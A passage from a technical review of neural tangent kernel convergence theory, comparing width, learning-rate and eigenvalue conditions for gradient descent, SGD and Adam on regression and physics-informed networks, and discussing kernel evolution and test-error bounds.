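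A width of order n² or n⁴ is enough only if λ₀ for the summed loss stays above a constant as n grows. This happens for random inputs in high dimensions, whose gradients are far from parallel. *On the Extreme Eigenvalues of the Gram Matrix in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Jin and Wu, 2026) reviews the known bounds. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar (2021) proved tight bounds for deep ReLU networks, but these hold with high probability only if the input dimension grows at least logarithmically with n. Montanari and Zhong treat two-layer networks with inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in at least about n^(1/ℓ) dimensions, for some integer ℓ. With 1,000 inputs and ℓ = 3, that is about 10 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

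In a fixed dimension, the inputs get closer together as n grows, so λ₀ falls. For any two inputs, λ₀ is at most ½(K∞₁₁ + K∞₂₂) − K∞₁₂, which is about θ/2π for ReLU and unit inputs at a small angle θ. If an odd number n of inputs are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 2π/n apart, so λ₀ is at most about 1/n. (An even number would include opposite pairs, which are parallel.) The width n⁶/λ₀⁴ that Du and colleagues require for full-batch descent is then at least about n¹⁰.

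Karhadkar and colleagues removed the need for high dimensions by bounding λ₀ in terms of the distance between inputs on a sphere. Jin and Wu extended this approach to PINNs for Poisson's equation, using networks without biases whose activation is the third or a higher power of ReLU. Their lower bound holds in three or more dimensions for any sufficiently separated points. Without biases, the points' distance from the origin also matters. If one of the points is the origin, the network's Laplacian there is zero for all weights, so the gradient of the residual there vanishes and K is singular.

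A small part of the total width is enough to make K well conditioned at initialisation. Bombari and colleagues showed that K can be positive definite at that point in a deep network with only about √n neurons, if n is small compared with d².

### What sampling costs

It is difficult to tell from the first table how much of the required width is due to minibatches, because the proofs also differ in other ways. Gao's paper proves full-batch and minibatch results for both plain gradient descent and Adam, using similar methods for the same PINN. The next table compares these results with the earlier theorems. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue for the averaged loss, N is the total number of points, and the last column gives the guaranteed fractional reduction of the loss per step.

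| PINN result | Width | Learning rate | Reduction per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch, Gao and colleagues (2023) | N²/(δ³λ⁴) | λ | λ² |
| SGD, Jin and Wu (2025) | 1/(δ²λ⁴) | λ | λ² |
| Full batch, Gao (2026) | 1/λ² | 1 | λ |
| SGD, Gao (2026) | 1/(δλ²) | 1/ρ_b | λ/ρ_b |
| Adam, full batch, Gao (2026) | 1/λ² | 1 − β₁ | (1 − β₁)λ |
| Adam, minibatch, Gao (2026) | 1/(δλ²) | (1 − β₁)/ρ_b | (1 − β₁)λ/ρ_b |

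For λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the width required for SGD is 10¹⁶ in Jin and Wu's theorem and 10⁸ in Gao's. Gao's full-batch width is 10⁶, so sampling accounts for a factor of 100 and the change of method for a factor of 10⁸. The 2023 theorem, which involves no sampling, requires more width than either SGD theorem.

For batches of one, ρ_b is about 1/λ, so Gao's reduction per step is about λ², the same as in Jin and Wu's theorem. Gao's newer analysis guarantees faster convergence only for larger batches.

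Most of the saving in width comes from bounding the movement of all the weights together and following the singular values of J. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi did this for regression in 2019. For well-spread inputs, their method gives a width of n²/(dδ²) for SGD after accounting for the radius of the ball. This is smaller than Gao's n²/δ when dδ is above 1, but it grows faster as δ falls. Polaczyk and Cyranka's width for ReLU, n^1.25, looks smaller than either, but it depends on LeCun initialisation. With the factor 1/√m, the corresponding width is n²/d.

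### Activation: a stable K or a large λ₀

Smooth activations keep K more stable than ReLU does, which helped reduce the width required for full-batch training in the first section from n⁶/λ₀⁴ to n⁴/λ₀⁴. But λ₀ depends on the activation and is smaller for smooth ones.

If σ is smooth, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at two inputs a distance θ apart differ by order θ, so the pair gives an upper bound on λ₀ of order θ², compared with θ for ReLU. With three neighbouring inputs on a line or circle, a second difference cancels more of the gradient and gives a bound of order θ⁴. For tanh, each further neighbour raises the power of θ again, which explains why λ₀ falls faster than any power of 1/n in a fixed dimension.

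For ReLUˢ, the cancellation stops at order θ^(2s−1) because a kink remains in a higher derivative. This order is θ for ReLU and θ⁵ for ReLU³.

| Activation | When the limit is positive definite | Order of λ₀ for neighbours θ apart | What changes K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No two inputs are parallel | θ | Neurons that flip |
| ReLUˢ, s ≥ 2 | No two inputs are parallel, or all are distinct if neurons have biases | θ^(2s−1) | Gradual change, as the weights can also grow |
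| Tanh with biases | Inputs are distinct | Below any power of θ | Gradual change in every neuron |

The orders in the table are for regression in one direction with evenly spaced inputs. A differential equation changes them because each derivative in the loss removes one degree of smoothness from the activation. For Poisson's equation, ReLU³ therefore behaves like ReLU in regression, with a larger λ₀ and a less stable K. This agrees with a result of Gan and colleagues, reported by Jin and Wu, that a loss with a single differential operator does not make the eigenvalues decay faster than in regression, though a full PINN loss has at least two operators.

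Neither kind of activation is better for all data. If the inputs are random and high-dimensional, λ₀ is of order one for suitable activations of either kind, and the required width depends on the stability of K. If the inputs are dense in a few dimensions, as the points of a PINN often are, λ₀ matters more.

### Learning rate and stability at an exact fit

The largest explicit learning rate in the first table, about λ₀/n² for batches of one, can be compared with the rate at which SGD becomes unstable near an exact fit. Near such a fit, the network is close to its linear approximation, and each step multiplies the residual by the random matrix I − η(n/b)KP, where P again selects the batch. As k grows, the logarithm of the size of the product of k such matrices, divided by k, tends to the largest Lyapunov exponent. If this exponent is negative, the residual of the linear model goes to zero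 on almost every run. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, use Lyapunov exponents to characterise the stability of SGD at interpolating solutions.

This kind of stability differs from a decrease in the mean loss. For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts xᵢw on two examples, where x₁² = 1.5, x₂² = 0.5 and both labels are zero. With batches of one, each step multiplies w by 1 − 3η or 1 − η, with equal probability.

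- The mean loss falls for η below 0.8. The one-step bound of Bassily and colleagues guarantees this up to 0.67.
- Full-batch descent multiplies w by 1 − 2η and converges for η below 1.
- SGD converges on almost every run for η below 4/3, because the product of the two factors is then less than 1 in absolute value.

At η = 1.2, the factors are −2.6 and −0.2. Full-batch descent diverges, but almost every SGD run converges, with |w| shrinking by a factor of about 0.72 per step in the long run. The mean loss still grows 3.4-fold per step because rare runs draw the first example many times. A proof that tracks the mean loss therefore cannot show convergence at such learning rates. In a network, repeated draws like these could also move the weights out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

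The gap is much larger when there are many training examples. With batches of one and gradients of length at most one, SGD on a linear model that can fit its data converges for any η below 2/n, whatever λ₀ is. For n = 1,000 and λ₀ = ½, this limit is 0.002, while λ₀/n² is 0.0000005, or 4,000 times smaller. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' learning rate for deep networks contains the factor 1/n⁵, which is 10⁻¹⁵ for the same n. The proofs need small steps to control the loss before SGD reaches an exact fit, where larger steps would still be stable.

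### How K evolves at large learning rates

Full-batch gradient descent on a linear model is stable if the largest eigenvalue of K is below 2/η. In the lazy regime K is fixed, so η has to be chosen to meet this condition. In ordinary training, the eigenvalue often adjusts to η instead. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then fluctuates around that value, a phenomenon called the edge of stability. For the squared loss, the largest eigenvalue of K behaves in nearly the same way. If a wide network starts with η above the stability limit, the largest eigenvalue of K can instead drop until training is stable.

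Jiang and colleagues studied the eigenvectors. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, with labels of ±1 and the squared loss, and stopped each run at roughly the same training loss. They measured the alignment between K and the vector of labels y by

yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Higher learning rates gave greater alignment at the end. Most of the gain came in short periods when the largest second-derivative eigenvalue was falling. In those periods the alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step, and in the periods between them it changed by 0.0003 and −0.0014. The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer, and Jiang and colleagues report that it extends to SGD.

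This affects the speed of convergence as well as the assumptions. Under gradient flow with a fixed K, the residual's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ decays like exp(−λᵢt). A guarantee based on λ₀ assumes the worst case, where the residual lies along the slowest direction. If training turns the leading eigenvectors towards the labels, most of the error can disappear much faster. None of the seven results covers this case, because the only property of K they use is a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue.

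### Where K stays nearly fixed

Recent work supports the view that K stays nearly fixed when wide networks are trained on the squared loss with small steps. In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared full-batch training with gradient descent for the infinite-width kernel, on inputs from a sphere in five dimensions. As the width rose from 64 to 512, the two sets of predictions grew closer and the weights moved less.

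St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object to calling such networks "lazy". In their experiments with wide ReLU networks, the activation of each hidden neuron changed very little, but the total change across the last hidden layer did not vanish as the width grew. They also prove that this layer does not stay constant. This is compatible with a nearly constant K because the total change, like that of the weights in the lazy regime, is of order one, which is small compared with the length of the whole activation vector.

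Depth can undermine the approximation in another way. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite work by Hanin and Nica and by Seleznova and Kutyniok, who found that K varies greatly between initialisations when the depth is large relative to the width. The convergence theorems for deep networks avoid this by requiring the width to grow much faster than the depth. Even at infinite width, the kernel's predictions on new inputs tend to a constant that does not depend on the data as the depth grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that tying the depth and the stopping time to the number of examples can prevent this.

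Cross-entropy is a clearer exception. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove that, at every finite width, some entry of the kernel K eventually differs from its infinite-width value by at least λ₀/(2n²) under gradient flow. If all entries stayed closer than this, the smallest eigenvalue of K would remain positive and the loss would go to zero. With cross-entropy, that requires outputs that grow without bound, and therefore unbounded weights. K would then also grow without bound, which contradicts the assumption that its entries stay close to their infinite-width values.

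The bound is only λ₀ divided by two million for 1,000 examples, and it does not show that K diverges, although experiments suggest that K does. Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 2,000 for 10,000 epochs on six points of a circle with alternating labels, and a network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to tell odd from even MNIST digits. In both, entries of K kept moving away from their initial values. The theorem concerns unlimited training, and wide networks can stay close to the kernel for any fixed time, so the theorem does not contradict the classification result of Zou and colleagues, in which training can stop once every example is correctly classified.

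### Test error

A guarantee of zero training loss cannot be used to infer how well the network predicts new examples. The conditions in the first table involve the inputs and the size of the labels, but not whether the labels follow any pattern. If the labels are coin flips, SGD still fits them, as the theorem guarantees, but the network predicts new coin flips no better than chance. Gao similarly notes that, for PINNs, a small loss at the chosen points does not show that the network is close to the true solution elsewhere in the domain.

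Proofs about test error usually avoid λ₀. Cao, Guo and Shi (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Two-layer Neural Networks*, note that the eigenvalues of K tend to zero as the sample grows, so a proof that needs a positive lower bound on them becomes unusable. They therefore compare SGD with a kernel method. The infinite-width kernel has eigenfunctions with eigenvalues μᵢ, and the target function has a coefficient cᵢ on each. The target's smoothness is measured by the largest s for which the sum of cᵢ²/μᵢ²ˢ is finite. A smooth target has small coefficients on the eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which are learned slowly, so training can leave those directions unfitted.

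The algorithm draws a fresh example at every step, shrinks the learning rate over time and pulls the weights gently towards their starting values. For s between ½ and 1, the expected squared error after T steps is of order T^(−2s/(2s+1)), or arbitrarily close to that rate, with a width of order T^(1+5/(2s+1)). For s = 1 and T = 1,000, the error is about 0.01 and the width about 10⁸, ignoring constants. Nitanda and Suzuki had earlier obtained faster rates for averaged weights, but with a width exponential in T.

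Cao and colleagues show that, for any sequence of examples, the weights after t steps are within t^(1−θ) of their starting values when the learning rate falls like t^(−θ). A wide enough network therefore stays close to its linear approximation until step T on every run, so the expectation covers every run and the proof does not need a stopping time. T must be fixed in advance because the bound on how far the weights move grows with T, and so does the required width.

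Zhou and colleagues extend the comparison to deep networks with smooth activations and a constant learning rate, using batches of one from a fixed training set. With the loss averaged over the examples, the expected squared difference between the network after T steps and full-batch kernel descent is, up to logarithms, at most of order

Cᴴ d(ηT)⁵/m + η,

where H is the depth and C depends on the activation. The first term shrinks with width. The second comes from sampling and remains in an infinitely wide network, so η has to fall as the sample grows.

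For s = ½ and no assumption on how fast the μᵢ decay, the test error exceeds the lowest possible error by order 1/√n. SGD achieves this in about n steps, or one pass through the data, with η of order 1/√n. Full-batch descent needs about √n passes, so SGD reduces the number of gradient evaluations by a factor of √n. Minibatches gave no such reduction in the bounds on training loss. But SGD requires a width of order n³, compared with n^2.5 for full-batch descent, again leaving out the dimension and the factor exponential in depth.

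Zhou and colleagues also require ηT to stay below n/log n, up to a factor that depends on the depth. Since the smallest eigenvalue for the averaged loss is at most of order 1/n, kernel descent barely reduces the error in its slowest direction within that time. Their bound on test error therefore applies to networks whose training stops well before they fit the training set exactly.
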